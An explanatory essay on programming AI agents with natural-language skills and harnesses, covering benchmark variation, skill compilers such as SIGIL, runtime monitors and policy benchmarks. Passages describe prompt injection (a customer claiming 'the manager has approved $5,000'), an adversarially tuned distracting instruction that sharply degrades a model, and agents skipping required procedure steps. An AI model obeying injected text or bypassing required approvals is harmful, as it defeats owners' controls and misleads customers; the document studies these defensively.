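The English versions did about as well as the code or better, and they were much shorter. The harness for software repair shrank from about 60,100 tokens of code to 2,900 of English. Both the runtime and the plain prompt ran on Codex, though, and its well-developed harness may explain some of their advantage. The plain prompt beat the runtime on all three benchmarks, so the runtime's extra structure didn't raise success. The runtime was also weak at passing information between agents. On a measure of how much information survived the handover, it scored 0.32 out of 1 for software repair and 0.55 for command-line tasks.

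The code harness scored low on Terminal-Bench because GPT-5.4-mini did not reliably end tasks in the way the harness required. The model had to call a completion tool, read a checklist and call the tool again, but it often replied "DONE" in plain text instead of making the second call. The harness then cancelled the first call and continued, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Of 89 attempts, 66 ran out of time, including 21 in which the model had already solved the task. The harness's developers had reported 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. Code can therefore contain hidden assumptions about one model's habits, much as a skill can contain workarounds for one model's weaknesses.

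With the harness in English, Pan and colleagues could add one component at a time to a basic version and measure its effect.

| Added component | SWE-bench Verified (points) | OSWorld (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after reviewing what failed | +5.8 | +8.4 |
| Saving progress in files | +2.6 | +13.9 |
| Separate checker | +0.2 | +8.4 |
| Producing several candidate answers | −1.6 | +2.8 |
| Condensing earlier text | −1.0 | −8.3 |

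Saving exact information in files raised scores on both SWE-bench and OSWorld, while condensing it lowered them. Producing several candidate solutions used about five times as many agents on SWE-bench and still lowered the score. The OSWorld percentages all match whole numbers out of 36. If there were 36 tasks, the 13.9-point gain is five tasks. Without repeat runs, we can't tell how much of that gain is chance.

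A harness written in English is a natural-language program, so it has the same problems with vague words and gaps. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that different models may interpret the same harness text differently, but they tested only one model. They recommend keeping permissions and safety checks in code.

### What does a comparison of models measure?

Suppose a model m in a harness h has the score

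s(m, h) = average + M(m) + H(h) + I(m, h),

where M is the model's general advantage, H is the harness's, and I is how well that particular pair works together. If model A runs in harness 1 and model B in harness 2, the difference between their scores is

[M(A) − M(B)] + [H(1) − H(2)] + [I(A, 1) − I(B, 2)].

Only the first bracket depends on the models alone. Running both models in harness 1 removes the second bracket but leaves I(A, 1) − I(B, 1), so the result can still depend on which harness the tester chose.

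In Huyut's table, Qwen beats DeepSeek V4 Flash by 5.1 points when both run in the basic loop. Giving only Qwen a reviewer widens the lead to 9.0 points. When both models have to search for the policy, Qwen trails by 7.6 points. Averaged over all five harnesses, Qwen leads by 0.8 points, which is too little to call either model better.

A shared harness isn't necessarily neutral, either. In the SkillsBench results of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 with skills scored 53.1% in OpenHands, behind GLM 5.1's 58.4%, but 61.2% in Claude Code. Without skills, Claude's scores in the two harnesses were less than a point apart. Skills raised Claude's score by 7.1 points more in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also gained more from the same skills in their own companies' harnesses, by 5.8 and 3.9 points. If repeated runs disagree 20% of the time, chance could typically shift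 each of these three differences by about 4 points, but all three favor the company's own harness.

Some reported harness effects are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for software work, but 34% in a general-purpose one. Other effects are hard to distinguish from noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's retail tasks by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, but random variation between single runs accounted for about two tasks.

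The harness affects model rankings more on some tasks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses ranked the same models. Its estimates run from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. Both estimates are imprecise, and the lower one could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.58. Better models may not remove the harness's effect. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses in how often they earned at least 80% of the credit (the correlation between score and variation was −0.73), but not in how often they earned full credit (+0.16).

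A researcher who wants to know which model reads programs better should therefore run each model in several harnesses and repeat the runs. The shop only needs to test the model and harness it will use together, but it would have to repeat that test when either changes. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite.

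## Can rewriting or compiling the program remove the variation?

The shop could change the program instead of retesting the same text whenever its model or harness changes. Rewording an ambiguous rule can help readers agree on what it means, but the model still interprets the whole text on every run. Other remedies adapt the text to a particular model, or translate parts of it into code before any customer arrives. Settling more in advance reduces how much the results can vary, but also how well the model can adapt to cases the author didn't foresee.

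### Adapting the text to one model

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, tested whether models need different amounts of detail. They used ALFWorld, a simulated home where an agent does household tasks by typing commands, and wrote the same advice in concise, moderate and detailed versions. One concise version was a single sentence about searching every surface and container once before returning to any. The detailed version broke this into six steps and added an example.

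Of the four Qwen3 models tested, the one with 4 billion parameters did best with the moderate version of the skill, and those with 14 and 32 billion did best with the detailed version. The 8-billion-parameter model did best with no skill at all. It tended to solve tasks with short, direct sequences of actions, and the skills made it explore and deliberate too much. Size didn't reliably predict which version would work best, since Gemma3-4B did best with the concise one, unlike the equally large Qwen3-4B.

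Yu and colleagues then built MASA, a system that rewrites skills for one model at a time. A stronger model reads a description of the target model and a record of its failures, then proposes a revision. The system tests many revisions and keeps the one that scores best. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld.

| Skills | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gap between best and worst (points) |
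|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 32.1 | 37.9 | 36.4 | 20.8 |
| Same for every model | 20.0 | 25.0 | 42.1 | 41.4 | 22.1 |
| Rewritten once for each model | 27.1 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 17.9 |
| Rewritten and tested repeatedly | 31.4 | 57.9 | 64.3 | 65.7 | 34.3 |

A single rewrite helped only a little, so most of the gain came from repeated testing. Every model improved but the gap between them widened, so tailoring can make each model better without making the models more alike. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the gap instead narrowed from 20.2 points without skills to 8.2 with tailored ones. The three larger models had been writing long passages of reasoning before acting and running out of steps, and the tailored skills largely corrected this.

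Tailoring a program to each model can also change what the program requires. When a WebShop customer wanted a particular color, the tailored skill for Qwen3-4B required an exact match. The skill for Qwen3-8B encouraged the agent to buy an approximate match, because that model had been giving up too easily and a near match earned partial credit. Each rule raised its model's score. In a real shop, though, a customer who asked for a forest green lamp might get an olive one from one agent and nothing from the other. An owner who tailors a program would have to keep a version for each model and check that the versions still express the same policy.

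### Improving the text automatically

A prompt tuned on one model may still be useful on others. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs a prompt on a few examples, then gives a language model the records of those runs, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. The model identifies what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set. Besides the prompt with the best average score, GEPA also develops prompts that do best on at least one example, since these may contain advice that the first one lacks.

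Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts tuned only on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 62.0, about three quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini, so most of the advice in those prompts evidently helped both models. But when each model used its own tuned prompts, the gap between their scores grew from 7.8 to 10.4 points.

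The same kind of search can find wording that makes a model perform worse. The researchers reversed GEPA's goal and looked for an instruction that left the task intact but lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on 30 competition maths problems. The one they found included irrelevant facts that a person would ignore, such as that honey never spoils, and cut the success rate from 76% to 10%. A shop that has tuned its text carefully therefore can't be sure that a harmless-looking addition, perhaps in a customer's message, won't make the results worse.

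### Compiling a skill into better text

Chen and colleagues had found that skills made some models worse, and they designed their compiler, SkVM, to prevent this. It breaks a skill's demands into 26 capabilities, such as arithmetic, writing shell commands and following a procedure, each with several levels. For following a procedure, the lowest level is three steps in sequence, the next is five to seven steps with branches, and the highest adds loops and checks. The shop's six steps need at least the middle level.

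SkVM runs short tests of every capability on each combination of model and harness. Testing two small models took 7 and 31 minutes and cost less than 10 cents each. Its compiler then compares the results with what the skill requires. If the model is slightly too weak, the compiler adds examples, makes instructions more explicit or tightens the constraints. For instance, one model couldn't handle relative file paths in a skill for making slides, so the compiler replaced them with full paths. If the model is much too weak, the compiler looks for another method, such as a database query in place of a Python program. It also writes a script that installs missing software before the agent starts.

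Compiled skills had the highest average score for all 24 combinations of eight models and three harnesses, and weaker models usually gained more. Compilation also reduced the harness's effect, as the largest gap between a model's scores in OpenCode and OpenClaw fell from 13 points to 5. The compiled skills lowered performance on 4.5% of tasks, compared with 15% for the originals. These figures may not be comparable, because the 15% is measured against using no skill, while the chart of compiled results uses the original skills as its baseline. In one failure, the compiler added an example file so long that it caused errors, and it needed three rounds of revision to fix them.

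SkVM does take some work away from the model. If the model keeps writing the same code with different inputs, SkVM starts running a stored template instead. With a template, extracting data from a PDF took less than 0.6 seconds, down from more than 10. But in a weather-forecasting task, the model's code didn't match the expected pattern in any of eight runs, so SkVM kept calling the model. Apart from these templates, a compiled skill is still mostly text that a model has to interpret on every run.

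### Moving part of the order into code

In *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents*, Shu, He and colleagues (2026) leave each skill as text and put only the links between skills into code. Their system, MetaSkill, starts a skill only after the skills it depends on have finished, and copies specified text from earlier skills into the input of later ones. If the shop had separate skills for assessing damage, getting approval and paying refunds, the refund skill could be made to wait until the approval skill had finished.

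They suggest putting a requirement in code if it has to hold across separate skills, refers to something specific, such as a named earlier step, and can be checked by software without judging the quality of the work. A requirement to finish the approval skill before starting the refund skill meets all three conditions. An instruction to choose the strongest evidence doesn't, so it stays in English.

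The links set which skill must finish first, whatever that skill found. MetaSkill would make the refund skill wait for the approval skill, but the model running the refund skill would still have to read the manager's answer and follow it. The model would also decide the order of steps within each skill. If the shop kept its whole program in one skill, there would be no links for MetaSkill to enforce.

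Shu and colleagues tested MetaSkill on 20 tasks that each needed two to four skills, with two models and three runs per task. Each task had one plan, which the agent received as prose, as a structured graph in its prompt, or through MetaSkill. The MetaSkill runs with GLM-5.2 completed all 264 planned skill calls and met all 282 ordering requirements, as the code should guarantee. The researchers don't report how often agents with a prose plan broke the order, so it isn't clear how many mistakes MetaSkill prevented.

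A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the finished documents, web pages and other products. Counting each tie as half a win, MetaSkill won between 55% and 66% of the comparisons with the two text versions. Only one of the four results, the 66% against the graph with DeepSeek V4 Flash, was clearly better than 50%. Enforcing the order between skills may make an agent easier to audit, but it didn't reliably produce better work.

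Nightjar, the system that mixes Python with English, lets the programmer decide what to leave to the model. The shop's programmer could write the 30-day limit and the $100 check in Python and leave only the question about damage in English. Cheng and colleagues compared Nightjar with hand-written connecting code on 25 programs, running each five times. Nightjar's versions passed 85% of the checks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 78% with GPT-4.1, while the hand-written versions passed 78% and 74%. Nightjar's programs were about 40% shorter but took three to four times as long to run. Nightjar did not narrow the gap between the two models, which was 7 points with Nightjar and 4 points with the hand-written code.

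Putting Python code around an English instruction also provides less protection than it seems to. In a conventional program, the model returns a value and the programmer's code controls how it is used. In Nightjar, the model can change the program's variables and run its own Python code. If it had access to the refund function, it could in principle call it before the $100 check runs. The researchers acknowledge that Nightjar's safeguards are incomplete. This freedom is useful for working with a graph of paper citations, but a program that pays out money needs tighter limits.

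### How SIGIL turns a skill into code

*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-stage compiler that separates a whole skill into steps that run as code and decisions left to a model.

1. A language model reads the skill and its accompanying files and lists the requirements. For each one, it records the passage it came from, whether the action is required, optional or prohibited, and any conditions. A further model check compares the list with the original and looks for omissions, such as a missing exception.
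2. The model rewrites the list in an intermediate representation, a form between the English and the final code. This has 13 kinds of instruction. SELECT, for example, asks a model to choose between given options, OBSERVE gets information from an outside source, and ACT does something with an outside effect. The representation also specifies which instruction follows which, and what information passes between them.
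3. The compiler checks the result. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether every value exists before a step needs it. Others need a model's judgment, such as whether the instructions really carry out each requirement. The compiler tries to repair any errors and gives up if they remain after a fixed number of attempts.
4. Fixed rules translate the representation into Jac, a programming language with built-in support for calling models. No model takes part in this stage, so the same representation always produces the same program.

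For a customer who reports damage, the refund program might come out as follows, with the owner's decisions and the running total included.

| Part of the program | Instruction | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order | OBSERVE | The shop's database |
| Decide whether the item is damaged | SELECT | The model |
| Check that the order is no more than 30 days old | COMPUTE | Code |
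| Continue to a refund only if both answers are yes | BRANCH | Code |
| If the price is over $100, get the manager's answer | BRANCH, OBSERVE | Code, then the manager |
| Pay the refund if the price is $100 or less or the manager agrees | BRANCH, ACT | Code |
| Add the refund to the day's total | COMPUTE | Code |
| Tell the customer | GENERATE, ACT | The model writes, code sends |
| Log the case and stop | ACT, RETURN | Code |

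No path through this program leads to a refund over $100 without the manager's approval. The model can't skip the check or do it too late, because it never chooses the next step. When the program needs the model, it gives the model only the information for that step. But the model still decides whether a lamp that "was basically in two pieces" is damaged.

The compiler's example comes from a skill for US health-privacy law. Before an agent sends patient data to an outside company, it must check that the company has signed the necessary agreement. Code enforces this check so that the agent cannot skip it, but a model determines whether a text contains patient data.

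SIGIL doesn't remove vagueness. If the owner had never defined "recent", the compiler should leave its meaning to the model as another SELECT, because the compiler's rules forbid adding requirements that the skill doesn't support. The gap at step 3 is different because the code has to do something with customers who have complained before, even if it only hands them to an agent with an open-ended task. The compiling model would have to choose what to do with them, but the owner could see that choice in the code before any customer arrived.

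### Adherence, success and cost

Dantanarayana and colleagues tested SIGIL on 11 public skills in which following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly, such as auditing information security or preparing clinical reports. They gave each skill three tasks and ran each of the 33 tasks three times per configuration. Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each compiled every skill once. Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B then ran the compiled skills.

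With the original text, average adherence ranged from 26.2% to 54.0% across the four runtime models. With the programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, it was 100% for all four. With the other two compilers, it ranged from 96.4% to 100%. An average of 100% means every run scored 100%, so by this measure Claude's programs removed the differences both between runs and between models.

The researchers also tried the two methods that change only the text. With GPT-4o at runtime, adherence was 32.6% with the original skills, 31.7% with SkVM's versions and 37.2% with GEPA's. These results may underrate both methods. SkVM aims to help models finish tasks, which they can do without following every step. GEPA might have improved with more than the 45 trials it got. A trial can include several runs, but Agrawal and colleagues used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per benchmark in their own experiments. Still, GEPA's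 gain of 4.6 points is far smaller than SIGIL's 67.4.

Compiled skills also helped agents finish more of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. On a score that gives partial credit, the gains were 35.7 points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama, 20.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. Claude had compiled the skills for all four, so the weaker models may have benefited from a stronger model's work, though that can't explain Claude's own gain. An ordinary agent still had to choose the compiled programs and supply their inputs, and GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 sometimes called them piece by piece instead of handing over a whole procedure. This doesn't explain why their gains differed so much, because both models did it.

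On the 11 compliance skills, the average call to a model used between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens, because it included only what that step needed. Total use fell by 21–45% for three of the models. Llama used 2.13 times as many tokens as before, because it had been stopping early and now completed the procedure. These figures exclude the tokens used for compiling, which the shop would have to repeat each time it changed its program.

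### How much does 100% adherence show?

GPT-5 judged whether each run satisfied each requirement, using lists that it had drafted and experts had corrected. For compiled programs, it examined the code as well as the record of the run. This is reasonable, because code can show that a prohibited action was impossible. But a run with the original text has no compiled code, and a judge may be easier to convince when it can read code that appears to do the right thing.

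The scoring was also strict about order. An agent that did two things in the wrong sequence failed every requirement attached to that sequence. This may partly explain why no model exceeded 54% with the original text. The strict scoring doesn't invalidate the improvement, but a model with 26% adherence didn't necessarily ignore three quarters of the procedure.

The perfect score is also surprising because an average of 16.3% of each skill's requirements remained as written instructions to the runtime model. Claude Opus 5 turned the other 83.7% into program structure, which includes requirements that the code met just by calling a model at the right point. According to GPT-5, even Llama 3.1 8B satisfied every applicable requirement in all 99 runs, although it had managed only 26.2% with the original text. Short, focused calls probably make instructions much easier to follow, but a perfect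 record from a small, old model is also a good reason to have people check a sample of GPT-5's verdicts.

Adherence also differs from correctness. The measure includes some of the model's errors of judgment, because the judge failed a requirement when the model's mistake sent the program down the wrong branch. But code can't improve the model's judgment. Suppose a model misjudges damage for 5% of customers and gets each of the other five steps wrong 1% of the time. It handles about 90% of customers correctly, or 95% if code does the other five steps perfectly. Only a better model or a clearer definition of damage can raise that figure further.

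Models also still differ in that judgment. If one model counts a faint scratch as damage 80% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, the compiled program's refund rates for items with faint scratches will also differ by 20 percentage points.

Compilation also moves some of the variation to the model that compiles the program. Claude Opus 5 turned 83.7% of requirements into program structure, GLM-5.3 81.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.3%. Claude and GLM kept the remaining requirements as instructions, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.5% of all requirements. Each model compiled each skill only once, so the experiment didn't measure how much a second attempt would differ.

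An error in compilation affects every run that reaches the faulty code. A model running the program directly might omit the manager's approval for 2.5% of large refunds, but if the compiler omits it, every large refund will go through without approval. The compilation error is worse but much easier to find, because a single test with a $150 lamp would reveal it. Once the shop has corrected the code, it will stay correct until someone compiles the program again. A new compilation could introduce an error anywhere, even if the owner has changed only the 30-day limit, so the shop would have to repeat all its tests.

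### Are compiled programs steadier?

SIGIL's evaluation doesn't show how often repeated runs gave different final answers. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compile Away Uncertainty* for SkillCompiler, a similar system that develops skills through practice. SkillCompiler divides a skill into small operations. If an operation has clear inputs, an explicit procedure and a result that software can check, SkillCompiler writes a program for it and tests the program before using it. It leaves the other operations to the model.

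Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted 100 maths problems three times each with different skills. The table includes SkillOpt, another method that revises a skill's text. A problem has a mixed result if the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others.

| Skill | Correct answers (%) | Mixed results (%) | Highest expected share of mixed results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 19 | 61 |
| Written by people | 28.3 | 13 | 61 |
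| Tuned by GEPA | 58.0 | 23 | 73 |
| Tuned by SkillOpt | 64.7 | 32 | 69 |
| SkillCompiler | 78.7 | 11 | 50 |

The last column takes differences in accuracy into account. If a model solves a problem with probability p, three attempts give a mixed result with probability 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p). For a given average accuracy, the expected share of mixed results is highest when every problem has the same p.

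GEPA and SkillOpt made the model much more accurate but less consistent. SkillCompiler gave the highest accuracy and the fewest mixed results, at 11%. That is 22% of the highest expected share, compared with 47% for SkillOpt, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. The human-written skill was about as consistent by this measure, at 21%, but mostly because the model failed the same problems every time.

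SkillCompiler also nearly eliminated the gap between models on these problems. Six models scored between 25.7% and 42.0% without skills, between 39.0% and 67.3% with GEPA, and between 76.0% and 78.0% with SkillCompiler, probably mainly because the models had little to do. With Gemini, the system made an average of 0.45 model calls per problem, so it called no model on at least 55% of them. On open-ended questions that required reading search results, where code can do less, the gap between the best and worst models was 6.7 points without skills and 6.1 with SkillCompiler.

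In ALFWorld, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 98.3% of the household tasks with SkillCompiler, and only 3% of tasks had mixed results. Programs carried out 87% of the actions. When the researchers disabled the part that writes programs, success fell to 53.5%, below the 79.6% the model achieved with no skill, and mixed results rose to 19.4%. Even with the programs, the agent took the same sequence of actions in all three runs on only 45% of tasks.

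Yang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that compilation reduces uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. They also note that testing shows only that a program works for the inputs and conditions tested. A compiled program can give the same wrong answer every time it runs on an untested case.

### Enforcement and judgment

Suppose a customer writes that her new lamp gave off sparks and scorched the table. A careful employee would stop working through the list, tell her to unplug it and alert the owner. In the compiled refund program, the model only chooses between "damaged" and "not damaged". It chooses "damaged", and the code pays her $95 and logs the case. A model that read the whole program and could use any tool might well have responded more sensibly.

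Compiling instructions into code can also make an author's mistake harder to avoid. In Hu and colleagues' logic problems, most models did well even when the instructions permitted an invalid step. A faithful compiler would copy such a mistake into the code, and no model could ignore it at run time.

Each method gives up a different kind of flexibility. With tailored text, the model can still respond freely to an unusual customer, but the shop may no longer have one program that suits every model. With MetaSkill, the agent can't decide halfway through that a planned skill is unnecessary or that another should come first. Nightjar keeps much of the model's freedom, but it offers weaker guarantees and takes a programmer's time. SIGIL also fixes the steps inside a skill, except for subtasks that are deliberately left open. SkillCompiler gives up the most flexibility when it answers without calling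 a model, which works only if the case fits a procedure it already has.

Whether to use code or the model depends on the step. Checking for the manager's approval suits code, because software can do it easily and missing it is expensive. The same is true of the 30-day calculation and the running total, which models sometimes get wrong. Judging whether a lamp is damaged is better left to the model, because a simple rule in code would be more consistent but often wrong.

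The shop can recover some flexibility without giving up the approval check. It could add a third option to the question about damage, for anything dangerous or unusual, and have the code send those cases to a manager. The model would still have to identify them, and different models would probably pick different cases. But the third option would provide a safe choice when a case was unclear, and the model still couldn't pay a large refund by itself.

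## Can natural language be relied on to program agents?

People argued about programming in ordinary language long before machines could run such programs. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) answered colleagues who found formal notation a burden and hoped a machine that understood English would take over some of the work. He objected that the total work isn't fixed, because communicating with the machine also takes effort, and a badly chosen language can make the job harder for both the person and the machine.

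Dijkstra's strongest argument is that a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a great deal of nonsense. If a Python version of the refund program used an undefined value called "recent", Python would stop with an error message. A model carries out the English version even if "recent" is undefined. Dijkstra thought that the naturalness people see in their own language is mostly the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". The AM-Bench experiments support him, because agents still finished their tasks when a rule was left out.

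The best reply to the argument for formal notation is that it doesn't help with things nobody knows how to define. No one has a formula for deciding whether a lamp is damaged, so a purely formal refund program would have to leave that decision to a person or replace it with a crude rule. Python also accepts a 300-day refund limit when the programmer meant 30, so a valid program can still do the wrong thing.

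Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as difficult to make as to use. Engineers have since made them, so he was too pessimistic about making them. He also guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in ordinary language, computer science would have consisted mainly of working towards a formal system. Compilers for skills and special keywords for prompts look a little like the start of that process.

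### The case for English

Andrej Karpathy, who coined "vibe coding", is the best-known advocate of the opposite view. He calls English the hottest new programming language, and in a June 2025 talk recorded in Conffab's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he described language models as a new kind of computer that people program in English. Slides for a 2023 talk hosted by ACM, a society for computing professionals, had already described a "natural language computer" and predicted that teaching models new skills would gradually replace programming.

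Karpathy (2026) gives a good example of why English might be better than code. Installing software usually takes a script, which becomes complicated because it has to handle many kinds of computer. He suggests instead giving a model installation instructions in English, which it can adapt to the user's machine, fixing problems as they arise. Chen and colleagues' tests with a missing library suggest that this works well with a strong model and less well with a weak one.

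Installation is a favorable case, though, because the user can usually see whether the software runs, whereas the shop might not learn for weeks that an agent had been refunding the wrong customers. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, quotes Karpathy as saying that "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In Python, any() is true if at least one item in a list is true, and all() only if every item is, which is the same distinction as the one between pass@k and pass^k. Karpathy, the leading advocate of programming in English, recommends partial autonomy, in which a person checks the model's work in small pieces, rather than leaving the program to run by itself.

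### Formal structure around the model

Some programming-language researchers want to keep programming agents in English but check what the agents do with the instructions. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes recording each run as a log of events and writing formal rules about the log. Software can apply some checks before the agent starts. For example, it might find that a prompt tells the agent to refund returned items but no tool shows whether an item has been returned.

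Other checks happen during the run. In their example, an agent looks up an order, checks the return policy and tries to refund $127. A monitor has recorded that the customer hasn't sent the item back, so it blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return. The shop could enforce step 4 the same way, with a monitor that blocks any refund over $100 unless the log already contains a manager's approval.

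Barke and Murali argue that an agent can be dependable without behaving identically every time. Operating systems run tasks in varying order, and programmers still rely on them because the system limits what can go wrong. This is a good answer to the claim that run-to-run variation alone rules out natural-language programs. The shop can tolerate differently worded messages as long as no large refund ever goes out without approval.

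The weakness is that somebody has to think of each rule. In another of their examples, an agent follows a rule about replying to emails but leaks a password between reading a message and answering it, and the monitor misses the leak because no rule mentions passwords. They suggest forbidding everything the rules don't explicitly allow, which would stop the leak but also a sensible response to a sparking lamp. Some rules also depend on words such as "damaged", and a monitor would have to use a model to judge whether they apply. Barke and Murali call such judgments "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". Their essay sets out a research agenda and doesn't measure how much any of this would help.

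Some narrower properties can be proved mathematically. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents designed to resist prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an agent obeys an instruction hidden in data it was only supposed to read. For example, a customer could attempt this by ending her complaint with "the manager has approved $5,000".

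In LLMbda, every value carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from it gets the same label. If the model reads an untrusted message, its answer is untrusted too, and a tool can reject it. The researchers prove noninterference, which roughly means that changing data with a restricted label can't change the probability of any result that the data isn't allowed to influence, leaving aside whether the run finishes. Proof-checking software has verified the theorem, which applies to the harness that actually calls the model. On a set of simulated banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It was about as useful as an agent protected by CaMeL, an earlier defense, with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning them on halved CaMeL's usefulness.

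The theorem is about where information can go, so it doesn't show that the model understood the information. In the refund program, the decision to refund has to depend on what the customer writes about the damage. The shop would need to make an explicit exception for that decision, which LLMbda allows, but the model could still misjudge the damage.

### Current results on written policies

Benchmarks based on company policies show how much of this matters in practice. In τ²-bench, an agent has to either refuse a request that the policy forbids or carry out a permitted one correctly (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). The newest member of the family, τ-Banking (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, *τ-Knowledge*, 2026), is much harder. The agent starts without the bank's rules and has to find them among 698 documents, some of which also describe tools it doesn't yet know it has. An average task requires about 19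 documents and 10 tool calls.

The table combines their results with those from *TAU-bench Retail* (an April 2025 leaderboard), LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which had the most recent banking scores at the start of December 2026.

| Test | Access to the policy | Best score (%) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, April 2025 | Supplied | 72.2 | 43.5 for the lowest of 7 models |
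| τ²-bench telecom | Supplied | 99.3 | 78.6 on average for 30 models |
| τ-Banking, March 2026 | Agent searches | 25.5 | 12.4 for the lowest of 6 model settings |
| τ-Banking, March 2026 | Needed documents supplied | 39.7 | 15.7 for the lowest of 6 model settings |
| τ³-Banking, December 2026 | Agent searches | 51.3 | 50.5 for third place |

Claude Opus 4.6 has almost solved the telecom tasks, but judging by the average score, many other models haven't. On the banking tasks, the best score roughly doubled in nine months, although the two sets of tests may have used different settings. The top three models, Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, come from different companies and are less than a point apart, a difference of less than one task out of 97.

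Even with exactly the documents it needed, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on only 39.7% of the banking tasks in a single attempt and on 26.8% in all four attempts. When Shi and colleagues sorted the failures, about 23% involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. For example, when asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards. About another 5% involved taking actions in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects a higher credit limit while a customer has a dispute pending, but many agents handled requests in the order the customer made them.

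The refund program is more like the telecom tasks than the banking tasks, at least in that its whole text fits easily in a prompt. A company with hundreds of interdependent policies should expect results closer to the banking results.

### How much does formal structure add?

Instructions written in English can prevent most rule violations. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports tests on SOPBench, which covers customer service in seven areas, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Without the written procedure, the agent correctly blocked 32% of requests that the rules forbade. With the procedure in its prompt, it blocked 94%, and with formal contracts checked by software, 98%. English therefore accounted for 62 of the 66 points gained. But the contracts also cut the remaining failures from 6% to 2%, which would matter a great deal if each failure were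 an unauthorized payment. A shop would have to turn vague prose into contracts first, a step the researchers didn't need because SOPBench supplies its rules as a graph as well as in words.

Another method is to give the agent one step at a time. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this on *SOP-Bench* (2025), a different benchmark with a similar name, which contains more than 2,000 tasks based on industrial procedures. Their server gives the model an instruction and releases the next only after the model reports a result. They compared this with putting the whole procedure in the prompt, using four models in 13 areas of work.

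When the prompt contained the whole procedure, agents often got the right answer without completing the steps. In business background checks, 31–49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that used fewer than half of the expected tools. An ordinary accuracy score counts these runs as successes. A shop would have a similar problem if an agent correctly guessed that a manager would approve a refund and paid it without asking.

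Giving the model one step at a time reduced such answers from 2.1–4.5% of all runs to 0.2–0.3%. The share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95% to 95–99%. The improvement is partly automatic, since a model can't easily skip to an ending it hasn't seen. But the share of runs that used every expected tool fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. The server sends the next step when the model reports finishing the current one, so the server controls the order of the instructions but doesn't guarantee that the model has followed each one.

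The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 points on a measure of accuracy that counts only answers backed by enough of the procedure. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of ordinary accuracy, probably because they could no longer look ahead or use a later step to correct an earlier one. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that a different kind of step-by-step control had the reverse effect, helping two strong models and harming weak ones. Whether a model benefits evidently depends on how the software divides the work.

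Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with standard keywords such as MUST and SHOULD, the exact tool for each step, numerical thresholds and instructions for unusual cases. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 82.6%. Changing only the keywords had made almost no difference in earlier trials, so the added details probably caused most of the improvement. This result supports both sides of the older argument, since the procedures were still in English, as Karpathy would point out, but worked better when they were more like the notation that Dijkstra recommended.

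### Do human organisations manage any better?

Companies have long relied on written procedures that employees interpret differently, as the two careful employees did with the cracked lamp. This is the best argument against demanding perfect consistency from agents. The argument is hard to test because benchmarks rarely report how ordinary staff would score on comparable tasks. Shi and colleagues had two reviewers confirm that each banking task was possible, but that doesn't show how often a busy clerk would succeed.

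But organisations don't rely on written procedures alone. Employees also learn how a company does things from training and colleagues, which settles many questions the procedures leave open. A model's training covers far more general knowledge than any employee has, but *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that it doesn't include a company's private knowledge. The shop's staff may all know that "recent" means 30 days, but the model can draw only on what other shops tend to do.

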